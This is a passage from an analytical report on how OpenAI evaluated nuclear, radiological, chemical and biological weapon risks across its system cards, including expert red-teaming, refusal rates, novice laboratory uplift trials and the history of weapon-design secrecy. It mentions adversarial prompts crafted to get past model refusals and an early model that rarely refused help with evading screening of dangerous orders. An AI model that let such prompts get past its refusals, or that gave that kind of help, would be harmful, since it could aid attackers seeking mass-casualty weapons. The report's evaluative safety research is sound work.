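The o1 card also describes a campaign in which experts from Signature Science, an organization that does national security work in the life sciences, tested whether pre-mitigation o1 could help design new chemical or biological threats. They rated 22 of their 34 scenarios (65%) Medium and the other 12 Low. By comparison, 24% of the nuclear and radiological conversations were rated Medium, though the two figures may not be directly comparable.

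With these numbers, the gap is unlikely to be chance, but the campaigns differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to the type of weapon. Different people did the rating. The chemical and biological experts designed scenarios about inventing new threats, while the nuclear specialists held free-form conversations about the steps of weapon development. OpenAI counted "scenarios and trajectories" in one campaign and conversations in the other, so the units may not match. The nuclear specialists also worked without classified information, which could have left them unable to judge the answers that mattered most. A controlled comparison would have needed tasks of similar difficulty and, as far as possible, raters who applied the levels in the same way.

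The o3-mini result is another reason for caution. The share of Medium ratings on nuclear and radiological topics about doubled when OpenAI changed the experts and the model, closing much of the gap with the chemical and biological figure. A Medium rating is also a loose measure. The Signature Science experts rated most of their scenarios Medium, yet found no significant uplift over existing resources in designing threats that were both new and feasible.

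If OpenAI relied on these campaigns when it decided that biology and chemistry deserved more attention, it relied on weak evidence. It had better evidence on biology from other tests, which a later section covers.

### Refusals and abilities

After the expert campaign, OpenAI checked whether the finished o1 would refuse the prompts that had led to Medium and High ratings. It refused all of them, so OpenAI rated it Low for radiological and nuclear weapons. For o3-mini, OpenAI reported the same check only for the prompts behind the eight initial High ratings. The finished model's answers were all rated Low, and most were refusals.

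These Low ratings describe how the products responded to plain requests. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but does not reliably remove the underlying knowledge, so the products still had the abilities the specialists had seen. OpenAI did not say that anyone had reworded the prompts or tried other ways around the refusals. For CBRN as a whole, its Safety Advisory Group rated o1 Medium both before and after safety training, "to err on the side of caution".

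Refusal training also barely changed o1's scores on the 87 sensitive multiple-choice questions. That may be acceptable, since answering an exam question is very different from coaching someone through a project, but it means o1's refusals were narrower than "refused all Medium and High prompts" might suggest.

Newer models can have the opposite problem, because refusals can make them look less able than they are. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63% on a set of biology questions, but 90% if every refusal or partial answer counted as a success, so the true figure lies somewhere between. Anyone judging a recent model's nuclear knowledge from the public product would face the same uncertainty, and would need a version without refusal training to resolve it.

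### System cards after April 2025

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has no levels for nuclear or radiological risk, so OpenAI stopped rating it in its system cards. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), for example, opens with ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement.

Version 2 left OpenAI free to run Hecla's questions on any model and publish the scores, so a missing rating does not prove that nobody ran a test. This applies to o3 in April 2025, GPT-5 that August, the later GPT-5 models up to GPT-5.6, and ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes ChatGPT agent as combining deep research's skill at long investigations with a browser it could operate and a terminal for running code.

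When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it was the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The preparedness chapter of its system card covers many tests of biology, cyberattacks and AI research, but gives no capability results for nuclear or radiological weapons. An appendix rates two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the same three categories.

Cost is unlikely to explain the omission. The two question sets already existed, and running 309 multiple-choice questions takes little time or money. OpenAI may have thought the questions were too easy by then to be informative, as it did with some of its biology tests. But in the biology section, it explained which tests it was retiring and described their replacements.

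OpenAI published results on how often Astra refused adversarial prompts, many of them written by other AI models instructed to get past earlier models' refusals. Astra refused 98% of the most severe biological prompts, 98% of the most severe violent ones, and 92% of the prompts about cyberattacks. OpenAI gave no separate figure for nuclear or radiological requests. Some may fall under violence, but a high average refusal rate in that category could hide a weakness on a few specialized subjects.

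Astra's other safeguards show the practical effect of the narrower list. A fast classifier scans conversations for content in "the two areas where we have deployed Preparedness Safeguards", which are biology and chemistry (counted as one area) and cybersecurity. If it finds any, a second model examines the exchange and can block the answer. A conversation about nuclear weapons would not set off this classifier unless it also touched one of those two areas. The same chapter's rules for escalating suspicious accounts also refer only to biological, chemical and cyber risks.

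The o3-mini card, by contrast, listed heightened monitoring for CBRN risks as a whole, because OpenAI then rated the model Medium for the entire category. OpenAI may still watch for nuclear misuse through general enforcement of its usage policies, and Astra's training may make it refuse such requests reliably. But the company described no dedicated nuclear or radiological monitoring for Astra, a far more capable model than o3-mini.

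### Whether the Department of Energy evaluation took place

In each of the four cards on its early tests, OpenAI wrote that it had used no classified information or "restricted data", the legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons and the production of material for them. This kept it from assessing certain steps in weapon development. OpenAI wrote that a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy", whose laboratories design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. It wanted the department's help on the security of nuclear and radiological materials as well as on weapons. Without that help, it wrote, "this assessment is limited by what we can test".

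On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to run a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that work on US nuclear weapons, would share it. Planned uses included the laboratories' work on preventing nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety.

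This agreement gave people qualified to evaluate a model access to it, but for use in their work rather than to test how much it could help someone build a weapon. A weapons scientist who relies on a model every day will notice what it gets right, and OpenAI staff with security clearances could hear about it. But asking for help with authorized work doesn't test what a terrorist group could learn from the model, and nothing in the announcement committed the laboratories to report on that.

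The later cards suggest that the evaluation had not happened by the end of February. OpenAI published the o3-mini card the day after announcing the agreement and the deep research card nearly four weeks later, and in both it still wrote that a full evaluation "will require" the department's collaboration. It repeated the sentence unchanged in the GPT-4.5 card. Less than two months later, OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked list.

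Since then, neither OpenAI nor the department appears to have announced that such an evaluation took place or published results from one. Astra's preparedness chapter lists no nuclear laboratory among the outside groups that tested the model's dangerous abilities. Those groups are SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, a cybersecurity company.

The full evaluation OpenAI called for probably never took place, though the public evidence can't rule out a classified one. Secrecy would explain why no scores or questions were published, but it explains less well why no evaluation was announced. The NNSA's testing of Anthropic's Claude, described in a later section, was public knowledge even though the details were secret. OpenAI could also disclose that an evaluation had happened, and which models it covered, without revealing anything about weapons.

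## Whether the stated reasons hold for each type of weapon

OpenAI had not measured nuclear uplift when it changed its categories, so its case depends on claims about the weapons themselves, mainly about physical barriers and classified knowledge. Decades of research by historians, government auditors and nonproliferation researchers support that case well on terrorist groups and nuclear bombs, but less well on states. There are decent reasons for dropping the threshold for dirty bombs, but OpenAI didn't give them.

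### Why fissile material stops terrorist groups

Highly enriched uranium and plutonium don't occur in nature in a form usable in a weapon. A government has to make them in industrial plants, and anyone else has to steal them, buy them or receive them from a government. The nuclear policy researchers Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that inspectors concentrate on this production stage because it takes large facilities or gives off detectable emissions, while a country could carry out the last stages of building a weapon in small laboratories that are hard to find.

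A terrorist group has nowhere to run such plants undisturbed for years. Better information about bomb design would not solve the group's main problem, so OpenAI's argument from physical barriers holds as far as design is concerned.

This argument is incomplete, however, because OpenAI's definition of nuclear risk includes acquiring a weapon as well as developing one. A model that helped a group find a seller or recruit a corrupt guard would help with the most important obstacle. A test made up of nuclear engineering questions would not detect this kind of criminal assistance.

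A high barrier also doesn't make the risk negligible. The National Academies committee that reported on nuclear terrorism in 2024 judged that the risk "remains significant". The committee warned in its summary that agencies could develop blind spots about terrorists if they shifted their attention to hostile states.

### The Nth Country Experiment

OpenAI's other claim about nuclear weapons concerns secrecy, and the US government once tested how much protection secrecy provides. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of two US centers for nuclear weapon design, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons by then, and officials worried that an unknown "Nth" country might be next. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the following year.

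The laboratory gave the physicists computer time and technical support but no access to secret information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's expression could give away an answer. They reached a final design after about three person-years of work, and the project ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test.

Whether the design would have worked is still secret. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets US government documents declassified, presents it as a credible weapon. In one document it published, a notice from the time, the State Department credited the physicists with "a workable nuclear weapons design". In another, James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the project's report, told officials that the experiment had succeeded. One of the physicists, David Dobson, recalled decades later that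 Frank had compared the likely explosion to Hiroshima.

The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, was more skeptical. Two reviewers at Livermore had checked the design with computer codes that the young physicists didn't have, and got different results. In an unredacted passage, the reviewers wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein found nothing in the project's summary report to suggest that anyone but the designers expected the bomb to work as planned, and he considered the Hiroshima remark too vague to mean much. On this view, people who cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design are going beyond the evidence.

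The documents the National Security Archive published in 2025 are weak evidence against Wellerstein's reading, because in them officials outside the design team call the project a success. But those officials were summarizing the project for colleagues, and the declassified text omits the calculations that would settle the question.

The experiment matters for OpenAI's argument even if the design was mediocre. Capable people worked out at least part of a classified subject from published literature, so information can be classified and still be obtainable. The government also still treats their reading list as sensitive. When the Department of Energy released the reports, it blacked out the whole bibliography of public sources. Part of what it is protecting is therefore how to select and assemble scattered public information, which language models do well.

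Other details of the project support OpenAI's reasoning. When asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they could not, because these three were in the top quarter of US physicists with doctorates. Frank also thought stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but understanding would be much harder to transfer. Much of this understanding is tacit, and weapons laboratories built it up through years of practice and review by senior colleagues.

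The physicists also never had to build anything. The project's cost estimates assumed a national program. The largest expense was plutonium, and the plants to produce it would have cost about $60 million (roughly $600 million today) and needed several hundred employees. Robert Selden, the physicist who joined in 1965 and stayed in weapons work, later said that a terrorist group could develop a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources".

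Under US law, then and now, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. The physicists therefore needed security clearances to work on their own ideas. An AI company that tested a model thoroughly enough to learn whether it could design a nuclear weapon might produce secret material on its own computers, so OpenAI was right that a company can't study the subject fully by itself.

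### States that want nuclear weapons

A government has territory, money and often a civilian nuclear industry, so it can make fissile material instead of stealing it. Technical help might shorten its weapons program or make the program easier to hide. OpenAI's definition of the nuclear risk covers both possibilities, but the physical barriers the company cited are much higher for a terrorist group than for a government.

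Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model that covers only states. They offer it as a way to organize thinking about the problem rather than as a forecast. One score, P, represents technologies that help a country hide a weapons program, including AI, 3D printing and design software. Another, D, represents technologies that help others detect one. The difference, P − D, determines the chance of detection.

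P starts at 20 and D at 50 because the researchers believe detection is well ahead today. P grows along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, which represents the limits of materials and physics. D rises in two modest steps, in years 3 and 7. The chance of detection is slightly better than even when the scores are equal, and it never falls below 10%.

The model also uses the rate at which states start secret programs, which Allison and Herzog set at 5% a year, reasoning that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance each year. The expected number of undetected attempts, R, is this rate times the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

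The table shows that probability for three speeds of technological progress. "Strong detection" means three large, early improvements in monitoring. "More attempts" means states start secret programs more often once they see that detection has fallen far behind.

| Scenario | P's initial doubling time | Ordinary detection | Strong detection | More attempts | Strong detection and more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
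| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Most of these figures depend on when concealment overtakes detection. After that, the chance of detection soon drops to nearly 10%, which leaves about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 expected undetected attempts a year. In the slowest scenario, concealment moves ahead after 6.3 years, and the remaining 3.7 years add about 0.17 expected attempts, or a 16% chance of at least one. Even if AI had put concealment far ahead on the first day, ten years would give only 0.45 expected attempts and a 36% chance. The 76% figure therefore depends on the further assumption that weak detection could multiply the rate of attempts by up to four.

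The inputs are much less reliable than the arithmetic. Allison and Herzog didn't measure how fast AI improves at nuclear weapons work. They took the slowest growth rate from the spread of technologies such as 3D printing, the middle one from computer chips and the time between two OpenAI models, and the fastest from a trend in which some AI abilities double every seven months. A system that becomes twice as good at writing software doesn't necessarily make a country twice as good at hiding a weapons program. They compared their 5% attempt rate with the number of secret programs uncovered since 1991, which leaves out any that were never found.

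At least one of their reported sensitivities also looks wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of about 6%. The model also counts all undetected attempts, whether or not they produce a bomb.

Some scholars doubt that new technology will help states much. Allison and Herzog discuss Montgomery's argument that governments struggle to absorb emerging technologies into nuclear programs. Complexity, tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed earlier efforts to use new hardware. Allison and Herzog answer that AI spreads faster than specialized hardware, and that most countries already have people who know how to use it. No publicly known weapons program seems to have provided evidence either way.

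The model still helps show why the fissile-material argument is weaker for states. Making the material is a technical task, and Allison and Herzog expect AI to help with it as well as with weapon design. They also find that better detection hardly helps if enabling technology advances fast enough. In that case they would turn to export controls, limits on access to model weights, and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting the bomb. A developer's nuclear threshold would fit among those measures, though a government could avoid it by training its own AI model or downloading someone else's.

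### Whether AI progress in 2026 weakens the argument from secrecy

In 2025, Allison and Herzog still had to answer skeptics who believed that language models couldn't produce new scientific knowledge. During 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades and obtained new results in mathematical physics. This makes the secrecy of weapons expertise less reassuring, because a model that can derive new results from public science might also be able to reconstruct some that governments have kept classified.

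Mathematics is a favorable case, though, because a computer can check a proof line by line, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and keep whichever one works. A weapon designer has no comparable check. American and Soviet designers used large numbers of test explosions to correct their equations and gain confidence in their weapons. Wellerstein doubted in 2012 that anyone could simulate a particular design from first principles. A model with only public data would lack the results of those tests, and reasoning alone may not make up for them.

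Materials are also still a constraint. Allison and Herzog write, "Design tasks compress quickly, but material throughput and physics impose hard stops." This reply is convincing for a terrorist group, which can't produce enriched uranium from theoretical knowledge alone. It is less convincing for a state with its own plants. The model's ceiling for concealment technology is six times its starting value, which leaves a lot of room for AI to help before physical limits prevent further gains.

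Better models may weaken the protection that secrecy gives without making a full test easier for a company to run. The danger could then grow while OpenAI's ability to assess it stayed as limited as before.

### Radiological weapons

The argument about fissile material does not apply to dirty bombs. Hospitals, factories and laboratories use radioactive material at thousands of sites across the United States to treat cancer, sterilize instruments and find flaws in welds, and some of it goes missing. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives a count of 4,356 "nuclear materials events" from 2013 through 2023, a category that includes losses and thefts. The count comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses these uses.

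The better case for not tracking dirty bombs is that a single one probably wouldn't cause enough harm to meet OpenAI's definition of "severe". GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019) summarizes two studies by Sandia National Laboratories, which found that radiation from a dirty bomb would cause no immediate deaths. They estimated that a large device could cause about $30 billion in damage and 1,500 deaths from the evacuation. For a considerably smaller one, the estimates were $24 billion and 800 deaths.

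If "hundreds of billions" of dollars in OpenAI's definition means at least two hundred billion, reaching it would take about seven of the large attacks. The threshold for deaths and grave injuries is closer, since 1,500 deaths plus a moderate number of grave injuries could reach two thousand. But almost all of that total would come from the evacuation, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it would count such deaths.

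An accident in Brazil gives some idea of how radioactive contamination affects a city. In September 1987, scavengers in Goiânia broke open a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic, and people unknowingly spread the radioactive material. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988), four people died and 28 suffered radiation burns. Workers demolished seven homes and several other buildings and stripped topsoil from large areas, which left 3,500 cubic meters of radioactive waste. A monitoring station in a stadium screened more than 112,000 people over two months, according to the IAEA's bulletin.

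The Goiânia accident involved no explosion, so it is an imperfect guide to a dirty bomb attack. A few people there handled the radioactive material directly, which could have been deadlier for them than an attack that scattered the same amount. But as in Sandia's estimates, radiation killed few people and the disruption was great.

A smaller leak in Seattle cost a total of $156 million, according to GAO. In May 2019, a contractor accidentally breached a radioactive source at a University of Washington medical building. The university closed the building for almost two years and had to move more than 200 research staff.

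US agencies disagree about whether such losses should count. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its security rules on deaths and injuries from radiation. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, also considers economic damage, as does an office in the Department of Homeland Security. The 18 experts GAO convened in 2018 generally thought economic effects and evacuation deaths were the most relevant measures of a dirty bomb's harm, because serious radiation injuries are unlikely.

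OpenAI counts economic damage, but its threshold for harm is so high that a dirty bomb could cause tens of billions of dollars in losses without meeting it. The threshold also doesn't depend on likelihood. A dirty bomb is more probable than a nuclear explosion, but a developer that screens risks by severity alone would not take that into account. Some of the laws discussed later in this report set a lower threshold for harm.

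Dirty bombs may also not meet the criterion that the danger be new. Homeland Security officials told GAO that trusted employees were most likely to attempt a dirty bomb attack, and such employees already have access and professional knowledge. In April 2019, an employee of an Arizona company stole three radioactive sources, intending to release the material in public. A chatbot would give such an employee little extra help, though it might give more to the untrained lone attackers whom officials also worry about.

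### Chemical weapons

OpenAI kept chemical weapons on the tracked list, but they may not meet the same severity test. In the best-known case, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour on March 20, 1995. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (2020), a ten-year follow-up, describes it as the largest terrorist attack on civilians with a military nerve agent in modern times.

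Counts of the victims of the Tokyo subway sarin attack differ. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, based on the people who received compensation. Jiji Press's 2026 news report *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* gives 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured.

The Tokyo attack falls short of OpenAI's bar of "thousands" of deaths or grave injuries, though it would easily pass if every injury counted. *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) lists 12 deaths, 54 severe injuries and 980 people moderately affected, with more than 5,000 seeking help. Deaths and severe injuries come to 66, and adding everyone moderately affected brings the total to only 1,046. Some survivors had lasting effects, so the original count of severe injuries may be too low, but it would have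 to be wrong by a very large factor to change the result.

The cult's earlier attack in the city of Matsumoto, in June 1994, was smaller. It killed eight people.

OpenAI's criterion covers severe harm that terrorists could plausibly cause, even if they haven't caused it yet. A more effective chemical attack could directly kill thousands of people, as Iraq's air force did at Halabja in 1988, though with a government's resources. By the same standard, a developer could also consider a worse dirty bomb than Sandia's, or several at once. But the radiation would probably kill few people, even if the contamination spread further.

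Chemical weapons have a similar problem with the requirement that the danger be new, since Aum Shinrikyo made and used sarin without AI. OpenAI can still call the risk new because its criterion includes who could cause the harm and at what cost. A mass-casualty attack by a couple of people with basic training would be new in that sense, even though one by a wealthy cult wouldn't. The same reasoning could apply to an untrained person with a dirty bomb.

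OpenAI didn't explain why it kept chemical weapons but removed radiological ones. The most likely explanation is that chemical weapons could plausibly kill thousands of people and that a company can test models on the relevant science without secret information. Keeping the category may also have been convenient, since OpenAI uses its biology results as the indicator for both biological and chemical weapons and didn't need separate chemistry tests.

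### The four types against OpenAI's five criteria

In the table, "OpenAI" marks a verdict that the company stated or that follows from its decision to track biological and chemical risks together. "Inference" marks the writer's judgment based on the evidence.

| Criterion | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes, since the material is in civilian use (inference) | Weak for terrorist groups, stronger for states (inference) |
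| Measurable | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (OpenAI), though mostly through biology tests | Largely, without secret information (inference) | Not fully outside a classified setting (OpenAI) |
| Severe | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (OpenAI), though Tokyo probably fell short (inference) | Probably not for a single device (inference) | Yes (inference) |
| Net new | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (OpenAI), but mainly for less capable attackers (inference) | Doubtful (inference) | Yes for terrorist groups; for states, only through greater speed or secrecy (inference) |
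| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes for the evacuation, less clearly for damage that cleanup can repair (inference) | Yes (inference) |

OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons in one Research Category, but they seem to fall short on different criteria. A nuclear explosion would clearly be severe, but a company can't fully test whether its model could help cause one. A company could do much of the testing for dirty bombs, but there are doubts about how much harm they would cause and how much AI would add to it.

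### Low risk and risk that a company cannot measure

The risk that a model enables a nuclear attack by terrorists seems low while governments keep control of their fissile material. A developer can reasonably test for this risk less often, as long as it publishes its estimate of the risk and says what would change that estimate. Model scores would be a poor warning sign, because a group without fissile material can do little with better advice.

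A company can't measure by itself the risk that its model will help a state's weapons program, but that doesn't justify testing less. Until a government does the testing, the company has to choose safeguards without knowing how capable its model is. AI progress since April 2025 has also made older test results less informative about current models.

OpenAI's listed response, heightened safeguards in consultation with the US government, suits that situation. It fits dirty bombs poorly, because OpenAI doesn't need secret information to test whether a model helps an untrained person more than a search engine does. The company could run a trial on a harmless planning task, compare the result with Sandia's damage estimates, and publish a reason for leaving dirty bombs off the tracked list.

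## The test results that drew attention to biology

The case for narrowing the thresholds rests partly on the barriers to building a nuclear weapon and partly on OpenAI's biology test results, which were giving the company cause for alarm when it rewrote its framework. In the deep research system card, published seven weeks before version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A model with that capability would be rated High, and OpenAI expected its models to reach that level "in the near future".

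OpenAI didn't mention these results in its paragraph on nuclear and radiological weapons, so we can only infer that they influenced the reclassification. But a company that expects to need strong safeguards against biological weapons within months has an obvious reason to concentrate its staff on that work.

### How deep research compared with experts

OpenAI rated deep research Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI based its warning about novices mainly on question sets, and it had scores from human experts for several of these.

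| Test | What it measures | Deep research's best score | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on things people learn from colleagues or from trying a procedure themselves | 72% | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers |
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on what went wrong in an experiment, some with images | 62% | 40% on average |
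| Protocol questions | Short written answers on how to fix an error in a published laboratory procedure | 28% | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the experts' consensus |

How alarming these scores look depends on which human baseline they are compared with. On the tacit knowledge questions, deep research beat most individual experts but not their pooled answers. The set has 60 questions, so the gap between 72% and 80% is about five questions. In virology, GPT-4o had already scored about 41%, just above the human average, so a model could beat that average without being close to High. The protocol questions are arguably closest to what someone stuck in a laboratory would ask, because they are not multiple choice. Every model scored below the median expert on them.

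OpenAI also showed deep research and its test results to a group of outside experts, who thought the system would not fully enable the average novice to create a biological threat. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI agreed that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in biology. "On the cusp" was therefore a forecast, based on how fast the scores were rising.

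Deep research scored about as well on the harder set of nuclear and radiological questions as on the questions about tacit knowledge in biology. OpenAI could say that the biology score was higher than most experts' scores, but it had no human comparisons for its nuclear questions.

### High ratings without proof

In June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach a High capability rating in biology (Fortune, 2025). A month later, OpenAI gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, the first product to receive it. OpenAI wrote that it was doing so as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

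ChatGPT agent's test results were only a little better than earlier models'. It scored no higher in virology, and it did best on the protocol questions but still scored below the median expert. Reviewers at SecureBio found it about as good as o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions chosen because they required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

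Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts also each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that didn't refuse. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, so this evidence counted somewhat against the rating.

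OpenAI justified the rating by arguing that each new model might look only slightly more capable than the last, while the series as a whole crossed the threshold. This reasoning fits the framework's fixed 2021 baseline. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards, even though nobody could be certain that it was dangerous.

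Anthropic had activated stronger safeguards for one of its own models for similar reasons that May. In August, OpenAI repeated the "definitive evidence" sentence almost word for word when it rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High.

By September 2026, OpenAI's test scores were more worrying but still not conclusive. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether to treat GPT-6 Astra as High, each with a threshold based on experts' performance. Because Astra refused many questions, OpenAI also reported scores that counted refusals as correct.

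| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Protocol questions | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The virology test had become harder since 2025 because a model now had to pick out every true statement and no false ones. These scores therefore can't be compared with those of deep research.

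Astra met three of the four thresholds, but met the one for tacit knowledge only if refusals count as correct. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High. It added that two of the tests might be saturated, meaning that models score too well for the test to distinguish between them, and that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". Astra did not reach OpenAI's thresholds on any of the four current tests for the Critical level, which ask a model to predict the results of biological experiments.

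OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026, and rated both High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change" in biology. SecureBio did not measure uplift, so its results couldn't prove that a novice would get dangerous help.

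SecureBio's work shows how tracking a weapon type can improve a model's safeguards. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test on evading the screening of dangerous orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. OpenAI has not described a comparable outside check on nuclear or radiological requests.

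A precautionary rating is also a fairly small burden, since OpenAI still released all these models, with more monitoring and stricter refusals. It responded to uncertainty in biology by adding safeguards, whereas it removed the threshold for nuclear weapons. It had more reason for concern in biology, because scores were approaching or passing expert levels.

### A laboratory trial with novices

OpenAI's tests leave out the people who would use the model. Trials that put novices in a real laboratory are rare, and most have involved ten people or fewer. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

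The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff taught all participants safety and gave them four hours of training in using AI, but no instruction in biology.

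The study had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus not known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. The main measure was how many people completed all of the middle three, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

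This result doesn't rule out uplift, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results came out. Those forecasts were also too high, at 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

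The AI group tended to do better on other measures. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean AI made success less likely.

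They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This result is less decisive than it seems because the steps come in sequence, so a group that starts better will tend to lead at every later step too.

The trial's results contrast sharply with the models' test scores. METR (2026) notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The AI group could use o3 every day, and for the last two weeks it had GPT-5, which OpenAI had just rated High. The control group had the internet without chatbots, which is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline. The trial was therefore nearly a direct test of whether that summer's models had reached the High threshold, and it neither confirmed nor refuted OpenAI's precaution.

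Participants' records suggest why good scores didn't lead to finished work. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and novices couldn't easily recognize the mistakes. People with AI requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because videos show how to do the physical steps. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

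Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets for which expert results existed. Yet the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so some of the models' ability was lost even without any lab work.

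The two studies used different tasks and people, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much of a model's help is lost in lab work. Together, they still make it hard to infer uplift from question sets, because a model with a high score may help a lot with planning but little with carrying out the plan.

The laboratory result is also not a safe upper limit for today's models. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warn against using their findings as a worst-case estimate. More practiced users, or people with more than eight weeks, might gain more from the models. But the organizers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

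### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

OpenAI uses biology results as the indicator for the whole biological and chemical category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. That is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't make a biology score informative about chemistry. Explaining why cells died in a dish requires different knowledge from helping someone make a toxic chemical. General reasoning helps with both, so the two abilities probably improve together in a general-purpose chatbot, but OpenAI has not published evidence of how closely they are related.

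A hypothetical model trained mainly on chemistry papers might score 20% on every biology test, well below the thresholds, yet give a chemistry student substantial help toward a known chemical weapon. It would meet the written definition of High but not the indicators, so it could go on sale without the safeguards that High requires unless someone brought other evidence to the Safety Advisory Group. A developer could produce such a model by accident if it removed dangerous biology from the training data but left the chemistry in.

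The reverse case, a model strong in biology but weak in chemistry, just gets more protection than it needs. OpenAI's leading models have been closer to this case since July 2025. OpenAI rates them High for the combined biological and chemical category, so its safeguards cover chemical weapons regardless of the models' chemistry skills.

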